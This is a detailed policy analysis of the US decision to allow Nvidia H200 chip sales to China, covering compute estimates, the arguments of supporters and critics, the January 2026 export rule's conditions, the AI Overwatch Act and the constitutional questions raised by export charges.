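If Epoch AI is right, the estimates from early 2026 overstated the relative effect of H200 sales because they underestimated Chinese production. Sales at the ceiling would have roughly doubled the computing power China gained that year. McGuire's December conclusion still holds because he assumed even more Chinese production, but it depends on sales about three times as large as the rule allows.

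By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei would have made 1.5 million Ascend chips in total, fewer than half a million of them 910Cs. Those figures are even harder to reconcile with the administration's reported view that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026.

Other Chinese companies make AI chips too, which lowers the percentages a little. Cambricon, one of the larger ones, hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, which together would have the computing power of about 75,000 H200s. But Epoch AI's comparison uses Huawei's paper specifications, and Huawei's chips perform worse in practice. Huawei also relied on foreign memory for about a third of its 2026 chips, much of it from a stockpile that Epoch AI expected to run out during the year.

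All these percentages compare H200 sales with one year's new chips, not with China's existing stock. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, put China's share of the world's computing capacity at about a quarter, compared with 44% for the United States, and argued that China had a surplus and didn't need the H200. CNAS used an estimate of about 14% for China and 74% for the United States. ITIF may have counted general-purpose data centres as well as AI chips, and spare general-purpose capacity would not help much with training a large model.

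A rough count of AI chips alone gives a smaller effect than the yearly comparisons. The H20s made by the end of 2025 equal about 218,000 H200s, and the 800,000 Ascends that Epoch AI thinks Huawei made in 2025 equal at most about 630,000. Adding Huawei's 2026 output brings the total to about 1.7 million, so another 890,000 H200s would increase it by about half. The count leaves out older Nvidia chips, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the true increase would probably be smaller.

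## What did supporters and opponents expect from H200 sales?

Supporters expected H200 sales to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software and take customers from Huawei, while American companies kept the newest chips. Opponents expected the sales to relieve the shortage of computing power that was holding back Chinese AI companies. Neither forecast has been properly tested. The Chinese government restricted H200 imports, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping its licensed chips to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

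### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, made the case at length that April in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He started from the claim that half of all AI developers are in China. Chinese developers publish many open models, which anyone can download and run, and had so far built them on Nvidia's chips. A model tends to run best on the hardware its developers tuned it for, so a company in India or the Middle East that adopts a Chinese model has a reason to buy Nvidia's chips, but would have a reason to buy Huawei's if Chinese developers switched to those. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

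He also thought the controls had given up a huge market and gained nothing in return. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, and that he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking this was a good idea (Fortune, 2025).

The think tank ITIF argued that each sale in China would move revenue from a Chinese chipmaker to an American one, which could spend it on designing the next generation of chips. ITIF opposed the government's 25% cut because it would leave Nvidia with less to invest. It wanted American negotiators to press China for market access instead.

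Administration officials put more emphasis on the chips they were still withholding from China. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee on January 14, 2026 that the H200 was a "suboptimal chip" and that Blackwell and Rubin would remain unavailable to China. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that he also said Chinese companies could not use H200s to build data centres in places like Malaysia, where they might compete with Amazon and other American cloud companies. At the same hearing, Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, welcomed the sales because they would let American technology "continue to be the standard, rather than the beta".

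### The case against selling

Most opponents considered Chinese AI companies' shortage of chips decisive. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity, leaving computing power as the only large American advantage.

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, supported this by citing Chinese scientists. His testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), described a meeting at Tsinghua University four days earlier. Lin Junyang of Alibaba had put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at 20% at most, citing the shortage of computing power. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI had said that the gap with the United States might be widening. Both men had a reason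 to stress the shortage, because their companies would benefit if Beijing allowed more imports. But Chinese companies had also ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz, which is stronger evidence of a shortage than the scientists' statements.

Huang did not deny that Chinese developers wanted more computing power, but he told Patel that China already had enough for the uses that worried Americans, so extra chips would not push it past a dangerous threshold. Patel replied that there was no such threshold, because any additional computing power lets a developer train a better model or run more copies of it. His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave American companies early access so that they could repair their systems before others had a similar tool. Patel argued that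 those companies would not have had that time if a Chinese developer had built such a model first. Huang agreed that this would be bad, but said the United States should respond by staying ahead and talking to China about misuse.

Patel had the stronger argument in this exchange. A country's hackers can do more with a million copies of a model than with a thousand, so the harm grows with the number of chips and does not stop at a threshold. But the harm from a small shipment could still be smaller than the gain Huang hoped for, so the policy question remains open.

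Opponents also thought Huang was measuring success in the wrong market. David Feith, a former senior director for technology on Trump's National Security Council, argued in his Senate Banking Committee testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), that the American AI industry includes cloud services, models and applications as well as chips. Selling more chips to China, he said, could help Chinese companies take business from American ones in all the other layers. Senators reminded Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that he had once held a similar view. At his confirmation hearing he had said of China, "let them compete, but stop using our tools to compete with us", according to Senator Wyden's office.

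Members of both parties opposed the sales. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, demanded a briefing on the evidence behind the decision, and eight Democratic senators called it a "colossal economic and national security failure" in a statement published by Senator Reed's office. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was closer to Nvidia's position than most of the other opponents. In *Warner's Statement on Trump's Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (2025), he agreed that the contest would depend on whose technology the world adopted, but objected to the administration's "haphazard and transactional approach".

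Some analysts thought both sides were exaggerating. Phillips-Robins (2025) argued in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, that a few hundred thousand H200s would largely replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented abroad. The estimated scale of smuggling makes this plausible. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025, with a median of about 660,000. A licensed H200 that replaces a smuggled one adds nothing to China's computing power, though it saves the buyer money and reduces legal risk. Sales in the millions would far exceed what smuggling could have supplied.

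### Would Chinese companies stay dependent on Nvidia?

The supporters' case depends heavily on the cost of switching software platforms. Developers program Nvidia's chips through its CUDA platform, which works with the tools that most AI developers use, such as PyTorch. ITIF points out that Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is built around Huawei's own tool, MindSpore. A company that has paid to move its code from one platform to the other may not want to move back. Huang compared CUDA to the x86 and ARM processor designs, which have kept their customers for decades because so much software depends on them.

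Patel objected that Tesla's cars and Apple's iPhones sold very well in China without stopping Chinese companies from building successful rivals. Huang answered that programmers can't switch brands in a day the way drivers can. That distinction is fair, but Patel had a better example in Anthropic, which runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. A developer with enough money and skilled engineers can therefore avoid depending on one supplier. Huang said only that this takes a lot of work. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can afford that work, though a small Chinese start-up might not be able to.

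Others doubted that the choice would be up to the companies. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in the council's collection of expert views that Beijing "buys today to learn today, with the intention to build tomorrow". Feith noted that China had built its own high-speed rail, solar, battery and drone industries without comparable American controls to push it, which suggests that easing the controls would not stop it from pursuing self-sufficiency.

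David Sacks, a leading supporter of the sales, conceded much of this within days of Trump's announcement. On December 12, 2025, he told Bloomberg Television, "They're rejecting our chips." In a Bloomberg story republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), he said the administration had meant to take market share from Huawei by selling China "not the best but lagging chips". He thought the Chinese government had "figured that out" and wanted "semiconductor independence".

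Sacks's remark went further than the evidence at the time. He was relying on the Financial Times report of planned limits, and Beijing had not publicly accepted or refused the chip. But the following year's restrictions were closer to his description than to Trump's claim that Xi Jinping had "responded positively". His remark also exposed a weakness in the plan, because high switching costs can keep a company with its supplier when it is free to choose, but they do little when a government is willing to force the company to switch.

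A fair test would need a period in which Chinese companies could freely buy chips from Nvidia or Huawei. Huang's theory would look right if they kept writing for CUDA while Huawei's chips improved, and Liu's would if they trained on H200s while moving their software to Chinese chips. There was no such period in 2026. In May Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei and blamed American export controls, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026). But Washington had approved H200 licences by then, so Beijing's restrictions were at least as much to blame.

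### What did Chinese buyers and officials want?

Chinese technology companies mostly wanted the chips. Phillips-Robins wrote in December that Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly pressing their government for access. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a survey of Chinese commentary by Wang and Delach, two student analysts at Georgetown University, describes the argument for access that Chinese companies had plenty of ideas and engineers but too few fast chips, which slowed training and limited how many users they could serve.

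Commentators who opposed buying pointed to the H20 ban of April 2025, which had cut off companies that had planned around the chip. The state newspaper Economic Daily argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the lost trust. Some writers feared that imports would take away orders that Chinese chipmakers needed in order to improve. Others revived the allegation that Nvidia's chips had back doors. In July 2025 an interview in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had warned that Nvidia used its CUDA software to lock in customers.

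Huang wanted to sell to China because CUDA is hard to leave, and Chinese commentators wanted to refuse the chips for the same reason. Remarks like Lutnick's about getting Chinese developers "addicted" strengthened the case for refusing.

Wei Shaojun, vice president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, held both views. In a January 2026 interview with Global Times, a state-run newspaper, he welcomed the "rational flow" of high-end computing resources, as Asia Times reported. He also advised companies to be cautious about ordering H200s and questioned America's "true strategic intent". Pottinger quoted Wei's remark in the same interview that the purpose of importing technology is "to catch up better", and took this as proof that Beijing saw Nvidia as a stopgap. Wei led an industry group and did not set policy, but his position fits what officials did.

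Chinese regulators looked for a way to let in some chips without giving up the domestic market. According to Trivium China's *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025), they were discussing a process in which buyers would have to explain why Chinese suppliers couldn't meet their needs. Trivium, a consultancy, predicted on December 9 that Beijing would not allow large-scale imports. A month later, Chinese authorities had reportedly told technology companies to pause their orders (Nusca, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*, 2026).

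McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 fit that explanation only if it was holding out for Blackwell chips. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations had suggested it might do that.

### Could Huawei fill the gap?

Huang argued that Huawei could supply everything Chinese companies needed. He told Patel that Huawei had just had the largest year in its history and had shipped "millions" of chips. China also has abundant electricity, so its companies can make up for slower, less efficient chips by running more of them. If Huawei could meet Chinese demand, withholding the H200 would do China little harm and would give Huawei the business.

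ITIF made the same point about whole systems. Huawei planned to link 8,192 chips in its Atlas 950 system, which would have 6.7 times the processing power of a 144-processor system Nvidia planned for the same year. Huawei then meant to combine Atlas 950 systems into clusters of more than 500,000 chips.

Opponents replied that comparing single systems does not show how many Huawei can build. In a letter to Lutnick published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Moolenaar wrote that total computing power was the "most decisive factor" in advanced AI. He added that critical parts of the Ascend 910C had come from Taiwan and South Korea, so its past output did not show what Chinese factories could make. McGuire calculated that even on generous assumptions Huawei would make about 600 of the 8,192-chip systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its own large systems. Each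 Nvidia system is far smaller, but not by enough to offset the difference in numbers.

Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI's higher count of Huawei's output would raise the share to about 4% to 6%. Even the higher range falls far short of filling the gap, so the opponents were right about quantity, although some underestimated Huawei.

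Patel thought Huang couldn't consistently claim both that Nvidia would win in China because its chips were better and that China would do just as well without them. Huang answered, "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have." This explains why Chinese companies would buy from Huawei under a ban and from Nvidia without one. But it also implies that they would be worse off under the ban, which is what opponents of the sales wanted.

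Selling H200s to deny Huawei customers would also achieve little if Chinese companies want more computing power than Huawei can supply, because they could buy everything it makes and import H200s as well. Phillips-Robins reported signs that Beijing intended to require customers to keep using Huawei's products and let foreign chips make up the difference.

Huawei's sales and prices would therefore be the best evidence. If H200s arrived in quantity and Huawei had to cut its prices or was left with unsold chips, the supporters would have been right about competition. If Huawei still sold all it could make, the H200s would have added to China's total computing power. Too few arrived in 2026 to show which happened. But Reuters reported in November that Chinese companies faced growing demand for computing power while Beijing was restricting imports, and that several large internet companies had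 each obtained about 10,000 H200s. This suggests Huawei was not yet able to meet the demand.

### Were the chips scarce?

Opponents worried that American companies would have to wait longer for chips if Nvidia also supplied China. McGuire wrote that Nvidia could "barely keep up with U.S. demand". Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200s in stock. Chinese orders for 2026 were nearly three times that number, and Nvidia had asked its manufacturer, TSMC, about making more.

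Kratsios said "We're not opening the floodgates", pointing out that the January rule capped exports at half of American sales. Huang told Patel that American AI companies heard about new chips first and got the first chance to buy them, and that Nvidia's newest chips were available in the United States "in abundance". ITIF noted that Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had both called electricity a bigger bottleneck than chips. If a company doesn't have enough electricity to run more chips, it loses nothing when Nvidia sells them elsewhere.

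The cap limits the size of a shortage for American buyers but doesn't prevent one. Suppose Nvidia can make 900 chips and American companies want them all. Under the cap, it could sell 600 in the United States and 300 in China, leaving the American companies 300 short. Whether that would happen depends on how many chips Nvidia can make and how many American companies want, which the cap doesn't take into account.

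The argument about scarcity is much stronger for newly made H200s than for those already in stock. Nvidia planned to fill its first Chinese orders, about 40,000 to 80,000 chips, from stock, according to The Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid February*. Those sales would deprive American companies of very little, because most of those companies wanted newer chips. But Nvidia also told Chinese customers that it would add production capacity for the H200, with orders opening in the second quarter of 2026. Making new H200s takes factory time and advanced memory that could otherwise be used for newer chips.

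Delivery times for Blackwell chips in the United States would show which side was right about whether H200 sales took supply from American buyers. The sales were taking supply if waits grew after Nvidia expanded H200 production and shortened when it cut back, but not if waits depended mainly on when customers could get electricity. In November 2026, Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. If Nvidia had made those chips with capacity it could have used for Blackwell, American buyers had lost supply without China gaining much from it.

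### Would the chips help the Chinese military?

Pottinger told the House committee that H200s would strengthen China's work on nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, drones, surveillance and much else. Horowitz argued that a military contest could peak well before the commercial one, because many American military leaders think Xi wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027.

The administration limited sales to approved customers, but an approved customer can resell its chips or rent out time on them. Phillips-Robins, who was less worried than most about the sales, thought the US government would struggle to stop buyers in China from transferring chips to others. Feith cited a Reuters report that two universities with close ties to the Chinese military had bought servers from the American company Super Micro, even though both universities were already under special export restrictions.

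When Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, raised nuclear weapon design and military logistics, Kratsios replied, "The Chinese already have access to chips that can work on all these." Huang said in May 2026 that China had "more than ample" technology for its national security needs, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. This is a good answer for tasks that need a few hundred or a few thousand chips, because an army can smuggle those in or take them from civilian companies, but a poor one for large AI models, which developers train on tens of thousands of chips and which the military could later adopt.

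In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number the bureau had licensed, according to FDD (2026). FDD, a think tank that favours strict controls, answered that even limited sales would give the Chinese military better chips than it could get at home.

Chinese military purchasing notices could help settle the matter, since researchers have already used them to show that the military seeks Nvidia chips. But the notices would have to show that a particular chip came from a licensed shipment rather than a smuggler, which is difficult once the chip has changed hands. They also would not cover a civilian company that did military work on its own servers.

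### Did a price make the controls negotiable?

Many critics objected to the bargain as well as the chip. In August 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said the 15% deal signaled to China and America's allies that US security principles were "negotiable for the right fee", as Gordon reported. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January that the administration had used export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations". Liu thought China had learned that Washington backs down under pressure, which would weaken any future threat to impose controls.

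Phillips-Robins saw some value in the chips as a bargaining tool, since officials could approve them in small batches and withhold each batch until China delivered something, such as rare earths. But that required something to trade for, and he noted that Trump had already secured a trade truce in October without offering any chips. He found "little strategic logic" in allowing the sales six weeks later with nothing in return.

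He was more worried about allies. For years Washington had asked Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up sales to China because controls were vital to their common security. The Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce advanced chips, and Huawei could make more of its own chips if those machines reached China. A Dutch government that saw Washington taking a share of Nvidia's sales might reasonably ask why ASML should lose business. If the allies loosened their rules and cited the H200 decision, that would be strong evidence for the critics. In June 2026 Feith said that Dutch and Japanese suppliers were still selling China large amounts of chipmaking equipment, but they had done so before Trump's announcement, so he could not attribute those sales to the H200 decision.

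## What did the January 2026 rule require of an exporter?

An exporter seeking case-by-case review of an H200 sale to China had to certify that it would not delay American orders, that total sales to China would not exceed half of the chip's American sales, and that no military user would get the chips or rent time on them. An independent laboratory also had to test every shipment in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule on January 13, 2026, and it took effect two days later. Critics doubted that officials could enforce the conditions once the chips reached China. By early December 2026, Congress was close to adding its own restrictions.

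### What changed, and what didn't

The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's summary, states that the presumption of denial still applies to re-exports, shipments from other countries, and transfers within China. To get the easier review, Nvidia therefore has to bring its chips from Taiwan to the United States first.

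Chinese companies still face a presumption of denial for data centres they own abroad, the limit Kratsios had described to Congress. McGuire called this limit a double-edged sword because it means every chip sold under the rule will end up in China, where developers can use it for training and other sensitive work.

### Which chips qualified

To qualify, a chip had to have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the memory that holds a model's weights while the chip works. The regulation joins the two limits with "and", so a chip had to meet both, although McGuire's summary joins them with "or".

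| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second (limit 6,500) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is 81 points, or 0.4%, below the TPP limit of 21,000, so the bureau probably set the limit there to allow that chip. McGuire wrote that the rule allowed chips 13 times as powerful as before. That figure compares the new limit with the 1,600 used in the old density test. Against the main limit of 4,800, the increase is about 4.4 times.

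Older chips such as the H100 are below both limits too. CNAS nevertheless expected the administration to license only the H200 and MI325X, because they were the only eligible chips subject to the new 25% tariff. CNAS estimated that if every eligible chip were licensed, China could buy computing power equal to 2.3 million H200s, instead of about 890,000.

The bureau added in the rule's introductory summary that a chip must already have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. That would stop a manufacturer from designing a new chip for China just under the limits, as Nvidia had done with the H20. But the bureau left this condition out of the regulation itself. The volume cap does block chips sold only in China, since a chip with no American sales has a cap of zero. A manufacturer could still export a new chip designed just under the limits if it also sold well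 in the United States.

### The conditions

**American supply.** The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer, allowing for normal lead times. This requirement covers orders for all of the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia could not certify an H200 sale that would delay an American customer's Blackwell order. The exporter must also certify that making the exported chips will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.

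The regulation caps the total TPP exported to China and Macau at 50% of the total TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counting from the chip's launch to the date of the application. The bureau's introduction to the rule describes the cap in terms of products shipped instead. The two methods give the same answer for a single model with a fixed TPP.

The American total includes past sales, so Nvidia didn't have to sell two more H200s at home for each one it sent to China. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the AI policy think tank IAPS, expected further American sales to raise the limit by about 150,000 chips a quarter at first. CNAS expected little growth because American buyers had moved on to newer chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, which favours managed sales, said the rule could allow as many as 2 million chips. McGuire's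 figures reach 2 million only when a million H100s are added to a million H200s.

**Military use and remote access.** The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Companies on the Entity List can't take part in the sale. None of these parties may use the chips remotely.

The exporter must also describe to the bureau the buyer's physical security and its "Know Your Customer" procedures for checking who its customers are. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list any intended remote user whose location, headquarters or parent company is in China or seven other countries, including Russia and Iran.

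The laboratory that tests the chips must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there, and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It checks the chip's computing power, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity against the application. It can choose a representative sample instead of testing every chip. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters that use it then lose the easier review until they find another.

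The bureau estimated that the 100 extra applications a year would add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes each. That seems far too low for a filing that covers American sales, factory capacity and a foreign company's customers. The law firm ArentFox Schiff took the burden more seriously in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau – But Adds Compliance Burdens and Certification Risk*.

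### An order for 10,000 H200s

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders 10,000 H200s from Nvidia to rent out to AI developers. At the reported price of $27,000 each, the order is worth $270 million.

Nvidia begins with the cap. If it has shipped 1.7 million H200s to American customers, as CNAS's figures imply, the calculation is:

50% × 1,700,000 = 850,000

The order would use about 1.2% of that allowance. If Nvidia had already exported 845,000 H200s to China, it could certify only 5,000 more.

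Next, Nvidia has to show that the sale won't hurt American customers. This is fairly easy if Nvidia has 10,000 unsold H200s that no American buyer wants, but much harder if it has to make new ones, because the H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process and advanced packaging as Blackwell chips.

The cloud company then describes its customer checks and security, and lists the remote users it expects. Most of its customers are likely to be Chinese, so the list could include nearly everyone who will rent the chips. The company also signs up new customers all the time, but the rule sets out no procedure for adding them.

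The company must also promise, through Nvidia, not to pass on model weights trained on the chips to users not named in the licence papers, unless the bureau agrees. Taken literally, this would stop a customer from training an open model on these H200s and publishing it, because anyone could download the weights. The promise applies only where a buyer or user rents out computing power, so a developer that kept its H200s for its own use could still publish its models.

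Nvidia files the application through the bureau's online system. It can submit some of the certification later if it commits to doing so before export. Without the certification or that commitment, officials return to a presumption of denial. If they approve the sale, Nvidia brings the chips into the United States and pays the tariff. The laboratory then tests its sample, and Nvidia can ship the chips to China after sending the results to the bureau.

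The restrictions continue after delivery. If the cloud company wants to sell 2,000 of the chips to another Chinese company, or move them to a data centre in Malaysia, it needs a new licence and faces a presumption of denial. But the company already has the chips, and the bureau may not find out if it moves them without a licence.

### Could officials check the promises?

The bureau wrote in the rule that it would "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, using any methods it thought appropriate. It did not specify which elements or methods.

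Some requirements are easy to check, because Nvidia has records of its American sales and officials can compare its exports with the cap. The effect on American supply is harder to check. IAPS noted that American customers could complain about late orders but would have to connect the delay to a sale in China. To find out whether exports had taken up factory capacity, the bureau would need to see order books and internal messages at companies such as TSMC, which have no reason to volunteer them.

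CNAS doubted that an exporter could honestly certify that supply was sufficient. Before the rule, TSMC's chief executive had said advanced manufacturing capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which makes about 60% of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, had sold out through 2026.

The conditions on use in China are weaker still. Chinese law requires companies to help military and security organizations, so CNAS thought it unrealistic to expect a company like Alibaba to screen them out as customers and report them. McGuire pointed out that the US Defense Department lists Tencent, another likely buyer, as a "Chinese Military Company". That list is separate from the bureau's definition of a military end user, so being on it didn't automatically rule Tencent out.

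A buyer can also hide who it is working for. According to CNAS, Huawei probably used a company called Sophgo to obtain nearly 3 million chips made by TSMC. Even an honest buyer might not solve the problem, because much of the Chinese military's AI comes from civilian companies. CNAS cited research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organizations that had won more than one AI-related military contract were civilian companies that reported no state ownership.

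False certification is a legal risk for an exporter, and Nvidia has a very large American business to protect. But McGuire argued that the Commerce Department would find it very hard to prove that an exporter had knowingly lied. Nvidia might not need to lie, because it could accurately report the checks its customer had described, and the customer could then ignore them.

IAPS called the conditions sound but said the bureau would have "almost zero leverage" after delivery. The H200 has no remote off switch, and a company that bought hundreds of thousands at once might not care about losing access to more. Smaller licences would give the bureau more leverage. The cloud company with 10,000 chips would probably want more, and the bureau could refuse its next order if the company broke the rules. But the bureau would first have to detect the violation, and IAPS cited a description of the bureau's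 enforcement as running on "Google searches and Microsoft Excel".

CNAS suggested requiring technology that reports a chip's location, which Nvidia had reportedly developed. The technology could reveal that someone had moved the chips to a military site, but not that a military user was renting them over the internet. It also would not cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called remote access "a path of least resistance" around the controls on physical exports.

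Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the rule in its press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that controls should change with technology and that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology. The same press release said the laboratory would verify the chip's "performance and security", but the regulation requires it to verify only the chip's technical capabilities and functions. In February, Lutnick told Congress that Nvidia "must live with" detailed licence terms, according to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026). Neither official explained how the bureau would monitor what happened inside China.

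McGuire thought the rule would block most or all sales if officials applied it faithfully, and would fail to protect security if they applied it loosely. He is probably right about newly made chips. But Nvidia could meet the supply condition and the cap with chips already in stock, and the rule's main weakness would then be what happened to those chips after delivery.

The bureau can also change the limits at any time. McGuire calculated that applying the same 50% formula to Blackwell in 2027 could allow the sale of 2.5 million GB300 chips. That would increase the computing power China installs that year by more than 1,000%, compared with using Chinese chips alone.

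### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress's main response was the AI Overwatch Act, which Mast had introduced on December 18, 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, eight days after the bureau issued its rule.

Khawam describes two levels of control in the committee's version. For chips like the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence, and Congress could use that time to pass a resolution blocking it. For more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's best Blackwells, the department would have to refuse every application. It would also have to refuse applications for many less powerful chips that first went on the market after January 1, 2026, so manufacturers couldn't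 design new ones to fit just under the top limit.

The committee also voted to cancel existing licences for the covered chips and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. The technical limits would then stay in place for at least 24 months, which would deal with the worry that the bureau could loosen them at will.

The power to block individual sales might be less useful than it sounds. Under the arms-sales system that Mast took as his model, members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval without ever stopping a sale. The president can veto a resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Khawam argues that Congress has more influence earlier, when the State Department privately tells committee leaders about a planned arms sale and usually waits if one of them objects.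 That practice is a custom, so a similar law for chips wouldn't automatically create it.

The White House opposed the bill. When someone on social media called the bill an attack on presidential authority, Sacks replied, "Correct." Around a dozen conservative influencers also criticized it within two days, and two of them made the same typo, using a lowercase L instead of the capital I in "AI". Mast blamed Nvidia, and Huang had publicly opposed the bill, but nobody had shown who paid for the campaign, if anyone did.

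Banks and Warren, who had proposed the GAIN AI Act, introduced a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act on April 30 (FDD Action, 2026). By mid-July, Banks had got it into the Senate's annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). That version would ban exports of the most advanced chips to China for 18 months. Before approving exports of weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce American supply, violate the limits on users or give unauthorized parties remote access.

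These conditions closely resemble the January rule's, except that the department would have to vouch for them itself instead of relying on the exporter's word. Officials would still struggle to check what happens inside a Chinese data centre, but they would have to answer to Congress if their assurances were wrong.

The Chinese government objected to the Senate's plan (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its own defence bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*), leaving negotiators to agree on a final version.

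On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the negotiators needed. The package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. A companion measure, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips.

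As of December 4, the AI Overwatch Act was not law. Both chambers still had to pass the final defence bill and send it to the president. The negotiators had not released the bill's text, so it was unclear whether they had kept the House committee's plan to cancel existing H200 licences.

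## Could the government lawfully take 15%, and then 25%?

The 15% share was probably unlawful, because Congress has banned fees on export licence applications and no statute let the president collect a share of export sales. The 25% charge has a firmer basis in statute, because the government collects it as an import duty under a law that allows duties. But the chips must now be shipped to China from the United States. That makes it easier to argue that the duty is really an export tax, which the Constitution forbids. No court has ruled on either charge.

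### What the Export Clause forbids

The Export Clause of the Constitution reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern states had feared that northern states would use federal taxes against their exports, so the framers denied Congress any power to tax exports.

The Supreme Court has had few occasions to interpret the clause. *United States v. International Business Machines Corp* (1996) concerned a federal tax on premiums paid to foreign insurers. IBM shipped products from the United States to its foreign subsidiaries, which often insured the shipments abroad. IBM paid the tax for 1975 to 1984 and sued for a refund. The government argued that the clause should allow a tax that treats exports the same as everything else. The justices rejected this argument by six votes to two.

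Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the opinion, also used more than a century of older cases to distinguish the taxes Congress may impose from those it may not. Congress may tax goods before their export journey begins, as long as it taxes similar goods in the same way. It could tax cheese that a manufacturer had contracted to export, for example, and the net income of an exporting company. But it can't tax goods already on their way abroad, or impose duties on goods "by reason or because of their exportation or intended exportation". The ban also covers some things an exporter can hardly do without, so the Court had struck down taxes on bills of lading (a carrier's receipts for cargo), ship charters and marine insurance for exports.

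Two years later, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp* (1998), the government tried a different defence before the U.S. Supreme Court. It argued that a harbour charge of 0.125% of the value of cargo, paid by exporters, importers and domestic shippers alike, was a fee for using the ports. The clause allows fees for services. In 1876 the Court had upheld a 25-cent stamp on packages of tobacco for export, because its price didn't rise with the quantity or value of the tobacco and wasn't excessive for the work involved. The harbour charge, however, rose with the value of the cargo, while a ship's use of a port depends on such things as its size and how long it stays. The justices unanimously held that the charge was a tax when it fell on exports. Congress's label did not settle the matter, because courts "must regard things rather than names".

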